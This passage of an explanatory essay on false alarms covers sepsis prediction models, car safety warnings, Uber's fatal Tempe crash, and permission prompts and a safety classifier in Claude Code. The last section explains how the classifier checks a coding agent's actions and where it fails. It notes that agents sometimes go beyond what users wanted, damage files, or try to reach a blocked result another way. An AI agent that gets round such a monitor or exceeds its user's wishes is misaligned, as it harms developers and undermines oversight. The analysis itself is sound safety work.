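Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. Hospitals can adjust it using their own patients' records, and by August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It was clearly better. It scored a patient with sepsis above one without it 82–92% of the time, compared with 65–84% for the original on the same patients. To compare the four systems, the researchers set each threshold to give a hit rate of 60%:

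| Health system | Base rate | Score needed | Patients with an alert | PPV for the whole stay | PPV for the next four hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 19% | 13% | 1.4% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 15% | 26% | 1.7% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 8% | 25% | 4.2% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 5% | 20% | 2.3% |

(The shares of patients with an alert are calculated from the other figures.)

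At the same hit rate, the original model had a PPV of 7–14%. But an improved model doesn't necessarily mean fewer alerts. At Michigan, the new version would flag about 19% of patients, almost the same as the original did in the earlier test. The hospital would be using the improvement to catch more sepsis, not to reduce the load on its nurses. (The two tests defined sepsis differently, so this comparison is rough.)

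Sepsis was also more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, but Michigan's PPV was lower because the model was worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. The threshold score needed for a 60% hit rate ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a threshold copied from one hospital could be badly wrong at another.

The values in the last column are so low because it counts each 15-minute score separately. The figures imply that only 0.2–0.3% of scores came within four hours of the onset of sepsis. If the alert looked 12 hours ahead, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each true one. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for the same patient. In a simulation, silencing them for eight hours greatly reduced the total but did not make the remaining alerts much more reliable.

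The hit rate of 60% also somewhat overstates the share of sepsis cases the alert catches. The new version can't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, and counting them as misses lowers the hit rate there to about 42%.

Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, ran the new version silently before letting it alert anybody. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) compared the model's scores with what happened in 198,494 visits. A threshold of 9 best balanced hits against false positives. At that threshold, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases and typically gave 3.4 hours of warning, but it flagged 21% of all visits, and only 11.4%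 of those alerts were true. No threshold made more than half of the alerts true, even when it was so high that hardly any patients reached it.

The PPV also depended on how the researchers defined sepsis. The hospitals had trained the model with a definition that 2.9% of patients met, and the PPV for that definition was 11.4%. It was 6.8% for a definition that 1.2% met, based on the one American hospitals use to report the quality of their care, and 5.9% for a definition that 2.0% met, designed for public health statistics. So two hospitals could report different PPVs for the same alerts and patients without either making a mistake.

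A review by Patel and colleagues at Northwell Health, a New York health system, mostly concerns the older model. They pooled results from 11 hospital sites and found that the model scored a patient with sepsis above one without it 65% of the time, still well below Epic's figure of 76–83%. They also note that a threshold of 6 gave a PPV of 12% in one Michigan study and 8% in another. The base rates were 6.6% and 4.9%, and that difference alone would reduce the PPV from 12% to about 9%. Epic told TechTarget that most of the studies in the review concerned its first-generation models, and that its current sepsis model can adapt to each hospital. Both points are fair, but most alerts in the 2026 tests were still false, even though those tests included that adaptation.

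### Do sepsis alerts save lives?

An alert that is usually false can still save lives if staff respond to the true ones. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system (plausible range 9% to 29%). About 14% of patients died overall, so this would mean roughly three fewer deaths per hundred patients with sepsis.

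Dutta and colleagues describe a comparison by Cull and colleagues (2023), in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the introduction of an alert using the original version of Epic's own model. They warn that the hospital may simply have started to diagnose milder cases. This can make an alert look effective when it saves nobody. Suppose that 14 out of 100 patients with sepsis die, and a new alert leads doctors to diagnose another 23 patients with mild sepsis, who would all have recovered anyway. The same 14 people die, but the death rate falls from 14% to 11.4%, a 19% reduction. Randomised trials that counted deaths among all patients, not only those diagnosed with sepsis, would avoid this problem.

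### An alert that clinicians answered

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a sepsis alert that a 285-bed American hospital began using in 2017 and four others adopted later. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) report in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* that doctors and nurses recorded an assessment of 89% of its 31,591 alerts over two years, 73% of them within three hours. They say that with most such systems, staff respond to only 6–45% of alerts, or the hospital has to employ dedicated staff to handle them.

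TREWS flagged about 7% of visits and had a hit rate of 82%. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they assessed. Even if all the unassessed alerts were false, the PPV would be about 34%. That figure depends partly on the clinicians' own judgement, which the alert may have influenced, but it is well above the 12% that the Michigan researchers found for Epic's original model. The high response rate fits the chemical plant experiments, in which people mostly checked alarms of similar PPV when they could.

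TREWS alerts were also easy to check. Clinicians at the first hospital asked for alerts they could verify, so the developers designed the system to send each alert only after the patient showed a measurable sign of organ trouble, rather than as early as possible. Doctors lost some warning time, but they had a sign they could check at the bedside.

Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at that hospital. They had disliked the previous alert, which followed simple rules and kept reappearing for patients whose diagnosis was already clear. One doctor called it "irritating" because it prompted for the same blood test every time the doctor opened a patient's chart. This hospital also turned off its alert, but replaced it with a better one, TREWS.

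Hardly any of them understood how TREWS calculated its risk scores, but this didn't bother them much. They had come to trust it by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues recommend it and reading how its developers had tested it. They could also ask for changes, including to the alert's sensitivity. The interviews can't show which of these mattered most. Some of the researchers had also helped to develop TREWS.

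The clinicians were more doubtful about acting before a patient had symptoms. When interviewers asked what would persuade them, the clinicians suggested evidence from a clinical trial or the experience of dismissing an alert and later learning that the patient had sepsis.

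## Collision and lane warnings in cars

Hospitals and air traffic agencies can order their staff to leave an alarm on, but private drivers mostly decide for themselves. New cars have several alarms. A *forward collision warning* alerts the driver when the car is about to hit something ahead, and *automatic emergency braking* applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. A *lane departure warning* beeps or vibrates when the car leaves its lane without signalling, and *lane departure prevention* also steers it back.

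### Why most collision warnings are false

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) accepted in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that reliable, low-cost radar would allow high hit rates and low false-positive rates. But they argued that imminent collisions are so rare that only a small share of warnings would be true, and that experience with other technologies suggested drivers would dislike the false ones. Song and Wolfe (2026) report in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* that data from ordinary driving have since confirmed the prediction about false warnings.

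Suppose, using invented figures, that a driver closes in on another vehicle or an obstacle 100 times a day, and that one of these approaches a year would end in a collision if the driver were not warned. The base rate is 1 in 36,500. With a hit rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%, as in the earlier worked example, the driver would get about one false alarm a day and one true alarm a year, so the PPV would be about 0.3%.

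For half of those warnings to be true, the base rate would have to be 1 in 100, which means the driver would narrowly avoid a collision every day. The designer could get the same PPV by raising the threshold, but the system would then miss about 30% of collisions. To keep the hit rate at 99% as well, the detector would need a d′ of about 6.4, compared with 4.65 in the example.

Earlier warnings cause more false alarms. Jones (2007), in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes this as the basic trade-off in collision warning, because extra time helps the driver respond but also gives the danger more time to pass by itself. A car braking hard from 60 mph (at 7 metres per second squared) takes 51 metres to stop. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, a warning about a stationary car has to come at least 3.4 seconds before the collision. If the driver needs 6 seconds,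 the longest response time in Jones's calculations, the warning has to come nearly 8 seconds before. Most drivers who are 8 seconds from a queue of traffic have presumably seen it and intend to brake, but the car can't detect that intention.

### Which systems drivers leave on

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, checks the settings of cars that owners bring to dealerships for service, so it doesn't have to rely on what drivers say they do. In its first such study, of Hondas, IIHS found that lane departure warning was switched on in only a third of the cars, but forward collision warning was on in all but one. The cars had both systems, so a general dislike of warnings can't explain the difference.

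Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, repeated the exercise in 2023 with 2,384 cars from six makers around Washington, DC:

| Maker | Main lane warning | How to turn the lane system off | Lane system on | Speed warning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazda | Vibration or sound, as the driver chooses | Button or menu | 99% | 22% |
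| Volvo | Vibration | Button or menu | 93% | 90% |
| Ford | Vibration | Button | 78% | 30% |
| Honda | Vibration | Button or menu | 75% | 78% |
| Hyundai | Sound | Button | 63% | 81% |
| Kia | Sound | Button | 56% | 76% |

(Only about half of the cars had a speed warning. The Kia figures come from 41 cars for lanes and 21 for speed.)

Automatic emergency braking was on in 93% of the 293 cars that let owners turn it off permanently. Most newer cars don't allow this. Ford's F-150 pickup does, because owners may attach equipment such as a snowplough to the front, and 14% of the F-150s had the system off.

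IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* reports that lane systems were on in 87% of the cars sampled, compared with 51% in a similar study in 2016. It concludes that carmakers have largely solved the problem of annoying lane alerts. Use did rise among Ford, Honda and Volvo drivers separately, but the 87% figure overstates the improvement. Mazdas and Volvos made up 60% of the sample because the researchers spent longer at their dealerships. Among the other four makers, lane systems were on in 73% of cars.

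The two makers that mainly used sound had the lowest rates. Hyundai and Ford drivers could both turn the system off with a button, so ease of switching off doesn't explain the gap between the two makers, though their cars differ in other ways. Cox and colleagues also cite a large field test in which drivers who could choose preferred a vibrating seat to a beep by nine to one. Lane warning was on twice as much in the car that offered this choice as in one that could only beep.

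Mazda drivers were the most likely to have the lane system on and the least likely to have the speed warning on, probably because at least one Mazda model left the factory with the speed warning off. Three of the five Honda models left the factory with it on. So drivers haven't necessarily rejected a system that is off. The same caution applies to audible speed warnings. They were on in only 14% of the cars that had them, but nearly all of those cars were Volvos and Mazdas. They were on in 16 of the 19 Hyundais and Kias.

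Switching lane warnings off probably leads to more crashes. IIHS found that cars with lane departure warning had 11% fewer crashes of the relevant kinds, and 21% fewer that caused injuries. If half of the drivers had the warning off but were otherwise like the rest, those who used it would have had about 22% fewer of the relevant crashes. No warning could prevent all such crashes, because in another study, of 631 crashes in which a car drifted out of its lane, 34% of the drivers were physically incapacitated.

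### Speed warnings that return at every start

Every newly registered vehicle in the European Union has needed intelligent speed assistance and emergency lane keeping since July 2024, according to FIA European Bureau's *Assessment of ADAS and DCAS* (2026). *Intelligent speed assistance* identifies the speed limit with a camera, a digital map or both, and either warns a driver who exceeds it or slows the car. Drivers can turn these systems off, but the British consumer group Which? says they must come on again whenever the car starts.

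Many drivers turn these systems off. GB News' *Drivers warn of 'terrifying' car features that make steering wheel 'suddenly spin'* reports that 54% of more than 1,500 drivers surveyed by Which? disabled at least one of five main assistance systems at least some of the time. Nearly half disabled speed assistance. Hines's *New IAG study* (August 2026) reports that 60% of drivers in an Australian insurer's study disabled safety systems. The insurer put the number of preventable casualties at 7,850. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that 56% of more than 500 truck drivers turned off lane keeping and nearly one in five frequently switched off their assistance systems.

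*Choosing a new vehicle*, a 2025 survey by the British road safety charity Brake, gave much lower figures: 10.9% of drivers had switched off speed assistance, 10.3% lane keeping and 5.7% emergency braking. But a separate Brake survey found that 41% had switched off at least one safety feature. Some of the spread must come from differences in the questions. A driver who turns off lane keeping on one narrow road a month counts as disabling it "at least some of the time", but an observer at a dealership would probably find it on. Surveys that include drivers whose cars lack the feature will also give lower figures.

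In every survey that gives separate figures, drivers reject emergency braking less often than speed or lane systems. That is odd if false alarms in the strict sense are the main problem, because collisions are far rarer than speeding and drifting across lines. Alarm load may matter more. Emergency braking hardly ever activates, so its alarm load is very low even if its PPV is also low.

### Wrong warnings and unwelcome ones

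Speed assistance does make mistakes. Salisbury (2026), in *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform*, describes road tests of three cars by a British research centre. European rules measure the share of the distance over which the car shows the correct limit. Thatcham also counted how often the car got it right when the limit changed:

| | Correct by distance | Correct when the limit changes |
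|---|---|---|
| Best car | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Worst car | 91.3% | 74.3% |

On a journey with 20 speed-limit changes, the best car would get about two wrong and the worst about five. Measuring accuracy by distance understates these errors because the car usually corrects itself before the next change. Some cars also displayed limits that don't exist on British roads, such as 15 and 100 mph. Thatcham engineer Yousif Al-Ani told Auto Express, "This is exactly why people are turning the speed-limit assist off."

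He may be right about some drivers, but most of those who told Which? that they had disabled speed assistance said they didn't need it. Only a survey that asked about errors separately could show how many would leave an error-free version on. This alarm also has a very different base rate from a collision warning. If a driver is speeding a fifth of the time, even a crude detector with a hit rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% would have a PPV of 69%. Most of its warnings would therefore be correct, but a driver who meant to go at 33 in a 30 zone would still find them a nuisance.

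Drivers complain that lane systems act both wrongly and unnecessarily. Half of the 42% who turned off lane keeping in the Which? survey found it dangerous, annoying or distracting. The system can steer when it shouldn't because it misreads a narrow road or fails to allow for a cyclist or a parked car. Many lane warnings are correct by the system's rule but unnecessary, because drivers often change lanes without signalling and the car can't distinguish that from drifting.

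Better sensors would reduce only the wrong warnings. Wrong and unwelcome warnings also seem to affect trust differently. Lees and Lee's simulator study, *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, found that false alarms reduced drivers' trust and compliance, whereas unnecessary alarms with an understandable cause increased both. A driver who gets a warning about a car that then turns off the road learns that the system detects cars. The gain in trust may not last through years of daily warnings, and a driver can fully trust a speed warning and still want it off.

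### Experiments with unreliable warnings

Experiments on false warnings seem to conflict, but an inaccurate warning may be worse than an accurate one and still better than none. Song and Wolfe cite evidence of the cry-wolf effect, but also simulator studies in which drivers braked sooner with a warning than without one, even when its false alarm rate was above 20%. If that rate is the share of alarms that were false, the PPV was as high as 80%, and these drivers had far more reason to respond than someone whose car gives a false alarm every day.

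Song and Wolfe tested how precisely a warning has to be timed. They showed 46 young drivers clips from dashboard cameras and asked them to press a key to indicate whether a hazard appeared on the left or the right. In some clips, three quick beeps began half a second before the hazard, a quarter of a second before it, at the same moment or a tenth of a second after it. People responded faster with beeps at any of these times than with no beeps. With the earliest beeps, they typically answered 0.08 seconds after the hazard appeared, compared with 0.29 seconds when the beeps and the hazard began together. At 60 mph, a car travels nearly 6 metres in the time saved. Accuracy stayed above 90%, though the earliest beeps reduced it by about 3 percentage points.

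Every clip in that experiment contained a hazard, so none of the beeps was a false alarm. The result supports early warnings with imprecise timing, but it can't show whether drivers would respond as quickly if most warnings were false. Song and Wolfe also describe an earlier experiment with visual cues that marked where the hazard would appear. People found hazards faster even when only half of the cues were right, but a wrong cue drastically reduced their accuracy. A wrong location cue can therefore do more harm than a mistimed beep, because it draws the driver's eyes away from the danger.

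### Uber's test car in Tempe

In the cases so far, drivers rejected a warning designers had given them, but Uber's engineers limited the emergency response of their self-driving test cars before anybody on the road could judge it. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo XC90, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

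NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that Uber's system delayed braking for one second after it detected an emergency, which Uber called *action suppression*. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take control. Uber said it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

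If the danger remained afterwards, the car would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision within limits Uber had set. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe.

Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking were also off, but for a different reason. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system might misread the other's signals, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Early reports did not clearly separate the two decisions. The Los Angeles Times (2018), citing the NTSB's preliminary report, said emergency braking was off under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The final report links concern about false alarms only to action suppression.

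Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly:

| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Operator | Volvo's system, in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down towards her phone | |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classes her as a vehicle | | |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Keeps changing its classification of her | | Warns the driver at 2.5 |
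| 1.4 | | | Starts emergency braking |
| 1.2 | Recognises the emergency and suppresses action | | |
| About 1 | | Looks up | |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer, at 39 mph | |

Volvo's braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulated versions of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The warning alone might have been enough. The car was 50 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact and could have stopped in about 22 metres on that road, which would have left the operator 1.4 seconds to react.

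Removing the one-second suppression of braking would not, by itself, have made much difference in the crash that killed Herzberg. When Uber's system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 43 mph. Uber also limited how abruptly the brakes could be applied, so they took 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum force it allowed. Braking immediately within those limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. Full braking, limited only by the road's grip and a fifth of a second for the brakes to respond, would have reduced it to about 14 mph.

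An earlier fault had used up most of the time available to respond. Whenever the system changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded its record of her movements and so failed to predict that she was crossing. It recognised the emergency 4.4 seconds after first detecting her. Better predictions would have raised d′ and let the car brake earlier.

Uber had a sound reason to worry about needless braking, because a car that brakes hard for nothing may cause a crash behind it. A false beep only annoys one driver, so by the decision rule braking should require stronger evidence than a beep. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times, though the NTSB doesn't attribute those crashes to false braking. A delay works well for some hospital alarms, but in Tempe it took up 1.0 of the last 1.2 seconds before impact.

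Uber's plan depended on the operator noticing an emergency before the car reacted to it. But she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. With so few emergencies, an operator could easily come to rely on the car. She spent 34% of the drive looking down. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against such complacency as contributing factors. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's warning and braking available during automated driving and let its own system brake to make a collision less severe.

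### Earlier, later, softer or harder to turn off

Jones tested *staged warnings* in a driving simulator, with a mild early alert followed by a more serious late one. In one version, the display also marked where the hazard was. Drivers who got the early alert avoided more collisions than those who got only the late one. They also responded earlier and more consistently, and rated the system highly for trust. As with likelihood alarms, a doubtful signal is given less prominence than a strong one. But Jones's drivers met several dangers in a short time, including a police chase and a cyclist entering their lane. A driver who gets a mild alert every day but has a near-collision only once a year may learn to ignore the early alerts.

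Staged warnings suit speeding better than collisions, because a few more seconds of speeding rarely matter as much as a late collision warning. European rules allow a visual warning first and a sound only if the driver doesn't slow down. The delay before the sound depends on how far the car is over the limit.

Later thresholds suit speed warnings for the same reason. Cox and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of American drivers would accept an audible alert at 10 mph over the limit, but only 30% would accept one at 1–2 mph over. Yet the Mazda and Honda models whose factory settings they knew started warning at the limit. In an American trial, an alert at 8 mph over still reduced the time drivers spent more than 8 mph over and more than 20 mph over. Cox and colleagues suggest using a percentage instead. A warning at 11% over the limit would start at about 28 mph in a 25 mph street and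 78 mph on a 70 mph motorway, so the margin would be smaller where pedestrians are most at risk.

Raising the threshold of a collision warning leaves less time to react for the driver who needs it most. The Volpe Center, an American government research centre, described a more selective approach, in which the car delays or softens the warning when the driver is already watching the vehicle ahead. If that removed nine out of ten false alarms in the invented example, the driver would get about three a month instead of one a day. It would also remove some true warnings, because people can look at a car ahead without noticing that it has stopped.

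Vibration makes false warnings less annoying, though it doesn't make warnings more accurate, and the field test suggests that reducing annoyance is enough to keep more drivers from switching lane warnings off. Automatic steering goes further by removing the need for the driver to respond. Cox and colleagues found lane systems switched on in 87% of the cars whose systems could steer and 59% of those whose systems could only warn, but the second group had just 22 cars.

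Making a system harder to turn off also seems to help. After adjusting for maker and other differences, Cox and colleagues found lane systems 15% more likely to be on if drivers had to turn them off through a menu instead of with a button. The European rule is stronger because drivers can't turn the system off permanently. A driver who disables lane keeping for roadworks and forgets about it gets it back on the next journey, unlike the controllers on Guam with their altitude warning.

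The rule is less effective with a driver who dislikes the system. Turning it off three times a day, at five seconds each time, takes about an hour and a half a year, which may be less trouble than listening to it. None of the surveys compares drivers before and after the rule, so its effect on use is unknown. The rule could also increase resentment if the warnings stay as inaccurate as those in Thatcham's worst car.

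Safety organisations have started to test for annoyance as well as accuracy. *Annoying car safety tech is a big 'turn-off' that must be stopped* (McNamara, November 2026) reported that Matthew Avery of Euro NCAP, which gives new cars their European safety ratings, had promised to improve these systems. IIHS's *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* (2026), a draft for rating American cars, checks whether speed assistance is on when the car starts, and aims to balance its effectiveness against what drivers will accept. In a survey, more than 60% of American drivers said they would accept audible and visual speed warnings, but they had not yet lived with them every day.

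## Permission prompts in AI coding tools

A *coding agent* is an AI model that does programming work by itself. It reads and edits files, runs commands on the developer's computer and uses the results to choose its next step. Most of these commands are harmless, but a single one can delete a database or publish a password. Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), it originally dealt with this risk by asking for approval, by default, before every file edit and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The agent displays the command and waits for the developer to approve it, refuse it, or approve it and tell the program not to ask again.

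These prompts protect the developer's own work, as the *Louisa*'s bilge alarm protected its own crew, and they are about as easy to switch off. One setting skips nearly all of them, and many people use it even though Anthropic put the word "dangerously" in the setting's name.

### An alarm that leaves the detecting to the person

A permission prompt works as an alarm with its threshold set about as low as possible. In this mode, Claude Code prompts whenever a command belongs to a broad class that could do harm, without estimating how dangerous that command is. Running a project's tests and erasing its history therefore produce the same kind of prompt. Within that class, the hit rate and the false-positive rate are both 100%, so a prompt doesn't change the odds that a command is dangerous. If 1 in 1,000 of these commands is dangerous, the positive predictive value (PPV) is 0.1%, and the person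 has to identify the dangerous ones.

Permission prompts often give the person approving them too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows the script to do whatever it contains. Of the study's 290 reports of agents damaging files, 80 involved a user who had turned on automatic approval and 31 involved an uninformative prompt.

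Reading every prompt properly is also slow. If each one takes ten seconds, a developer spends nearly three hours reading 1,000 prompts to find one dangerous command. That is worthwhile if the command would have wiped a customer database, but not if it would only have overwritten a scratch file.

### How to read a 97% approval rate

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. It describes *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had either bypassed the prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. Nearly half of active command-line users had written standing rules that approved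 some commands in advance. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything.

The approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were inattentive. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who read every prompt carefully and refused only the dangerous commands would approve 99.9%. Real users refused 3%, thirty times as many, presumably because a command can be wrong for the job without being dangerous.

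Anthropic contrasts this with plans. When Claude, the model inside Claude Code, proposes a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time, so they do push back on some dialogs. But asking for changes to a draft is an ordinary part of planning. Plans are also probably unsatisfactory far more often than single commands are dangerous, in which case a perfectly attentive user would reject more plans than commands.

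Developers' own accounts are better evidence of inattention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. People who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not significantly less likely to do this than the others (61% compared with 67%).

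Developers who knew about the danger reported less careful review. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users may hear of more incidents and face more prompts, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample was not meant to be representative, and people may misjudge their own habits.

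Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found a similar drift in code review, a slower kind of approval. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient towards all code. They may have grown careless, or the agents' code may have improved and needed fewer comments. Yu and colleagues lean towards the first explanation but had no measure of the code's quality.

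Interviews and surveys can't settle this, because someone who approves everything may be confident, tired or running late. For this reason, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns toolmakers against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust.

### One dangerous command among harmless ones

Researchers can infer carelessness from an approval rate only if they know which commands were dangerous. Anthropic met this condition in a coding study with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

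Anthropic also ran the same commands past its *classifier*, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions in place of a person:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

(The 137 and the 110 follow from the published figures.)

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Together they would have caught 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing as a second check. The testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, which suggests that the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same ones.

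Testers also did worse in longer sessions, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the cry-wolf effect from the laboratory experiments, since a long run of harmless prompts came first. Part of the drop could also reflect differences between people, because testers who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt came at a random point. Either way, fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure, because about five in six testers approved the command even when it came early.

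The testers had little reason to be careful, because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own code and would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted. Under the decision rule, someone with nothing to lose should approve every prompt. A developer connected to a live customer database has a much stronger reason to read each one. However, the testers knew about the evaluation, which may have made them more careful than usual.

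Anthropic was also testing its own product and wanted to make the classifier the default. The published comparison gives no false-positive rate for the classifier, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The test is good evidence that people click through prompts when little is at stake, but weaker evidence of how much safer the classifier is in real work.

Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users had chosen which mode to work in, and an AI model graded the harm. Also, if the software flagged more harmless sessions from one mode, the share with serious harm would be lower in that mode even if it were no safer.

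### A classifier in two stages

Anthropic calls the setting that uses the classifier *auto mode*. In this mode, the agent can read and search files without going through the classifier, because these actions can't change anything. It can also edit files inside the project folder without a check, because developers can usually inspect and undo the edits with *version control*, software that records changes to files. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier.

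The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision, and the output because it may contain hostile instructions from a web page or file.

In the version from March 2026, a fast first stage gave a yes-or-no answer and had instructions to block if in doubt. A second stage ran only if the first answered "block", and it reasoned through the case and made the final decision. Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone had a false-positive rate of 8.5% and missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions. With both stages, the false-positive rate fell to 0.4%, but the miss rate rose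 to 17%.

Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. This base rate is an assumption, not a measurement. For 100,000 actions, the three arrangements compare like this:

| | Alarms | Dangers caught | PPV | False alarms per danger caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a person about every action | 100,000 | 14 | 0.1% | about 7,300 |
| First stage alone | 8,585 | 93 | 1.1% | 91 |
| Both stages | 483 | 83 | 17% | 5 |

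(The first row assumes that people catch 13.6% of dangers, as the testers did.)

The second stage removes about 8,100 false alarms and lets about 10 more dangers through. Raising the first stage's threshold could have removed as many false alarms, but more dangers would have got through. If the evidence is normally distributed, the first stage has a d′ of about 2.9, and raising its threshold to reach a false-positive rate of 0.4% would have left a hit rate of about 59%. Together, the two stages have a hit rate of 83% at the same false-positive rate, which corresponds to a d′ of about 3.6. So the extra reasoning made the system better at telling danger from safety, as well as more reluctant to block.

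These figures are rough because they come from only 52 cases. The true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The test also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because its cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic concluded that the classifier was a big improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reads every prompt.

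Later changes gave the classifier more information, such as whether code was about to be sent to a public or a private destination. The miss rate on artificial attacks created by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had used some of those attacks to guide the improvements, but the classifier also did better on a separate set that Anthropic never had access to.

### Who pays for a false alarm

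Even with both stages, about five out of six blocks would be false at the assumed base rate. A person who got such alarms all day might well start to ignore them, but the agent can't ignore a block, because the blocked command doesn't run. The agent gets a refusal with a reason and usually finds another way to do the job. It therefore complies with every block, however many earlier ones were false, which removes the main way false alarms cause misses.

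The time needed to catch each danger also differs greatly. If a needless retry wastes ten seconds, the two-stage classifier's false alarms use about 48 seconds of computer time for each danger it catches. A person who clicks through prompts in two seconds each, and catches as few dangers as the testers did, spends about four hours per catch. A prompt can also delay a job for much longer than it takes to answer, for example overnight if it appears just after the developer has gone to bed.

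A false block can be more disruptive than this if the blocked command was the only way to finish the task. The agent may also try to reach the same forbidden result another way, although it is instructed not to. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 actions to reach 20 blocks through false alarms alone. Three in a row can happen much sooner, because an agent that retries a similar command is likely to trigger the same mistake.

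*RESCUE*, the October 2026 study of monitors that make a failing robot start again, shows how low the false-alarm rate must be when a needless stop does a lot of harm. Even if a detector recognised every failure at the first moment, its stops would do more harm than good once its false-alarm rate exceeded 2.0–3.3%.

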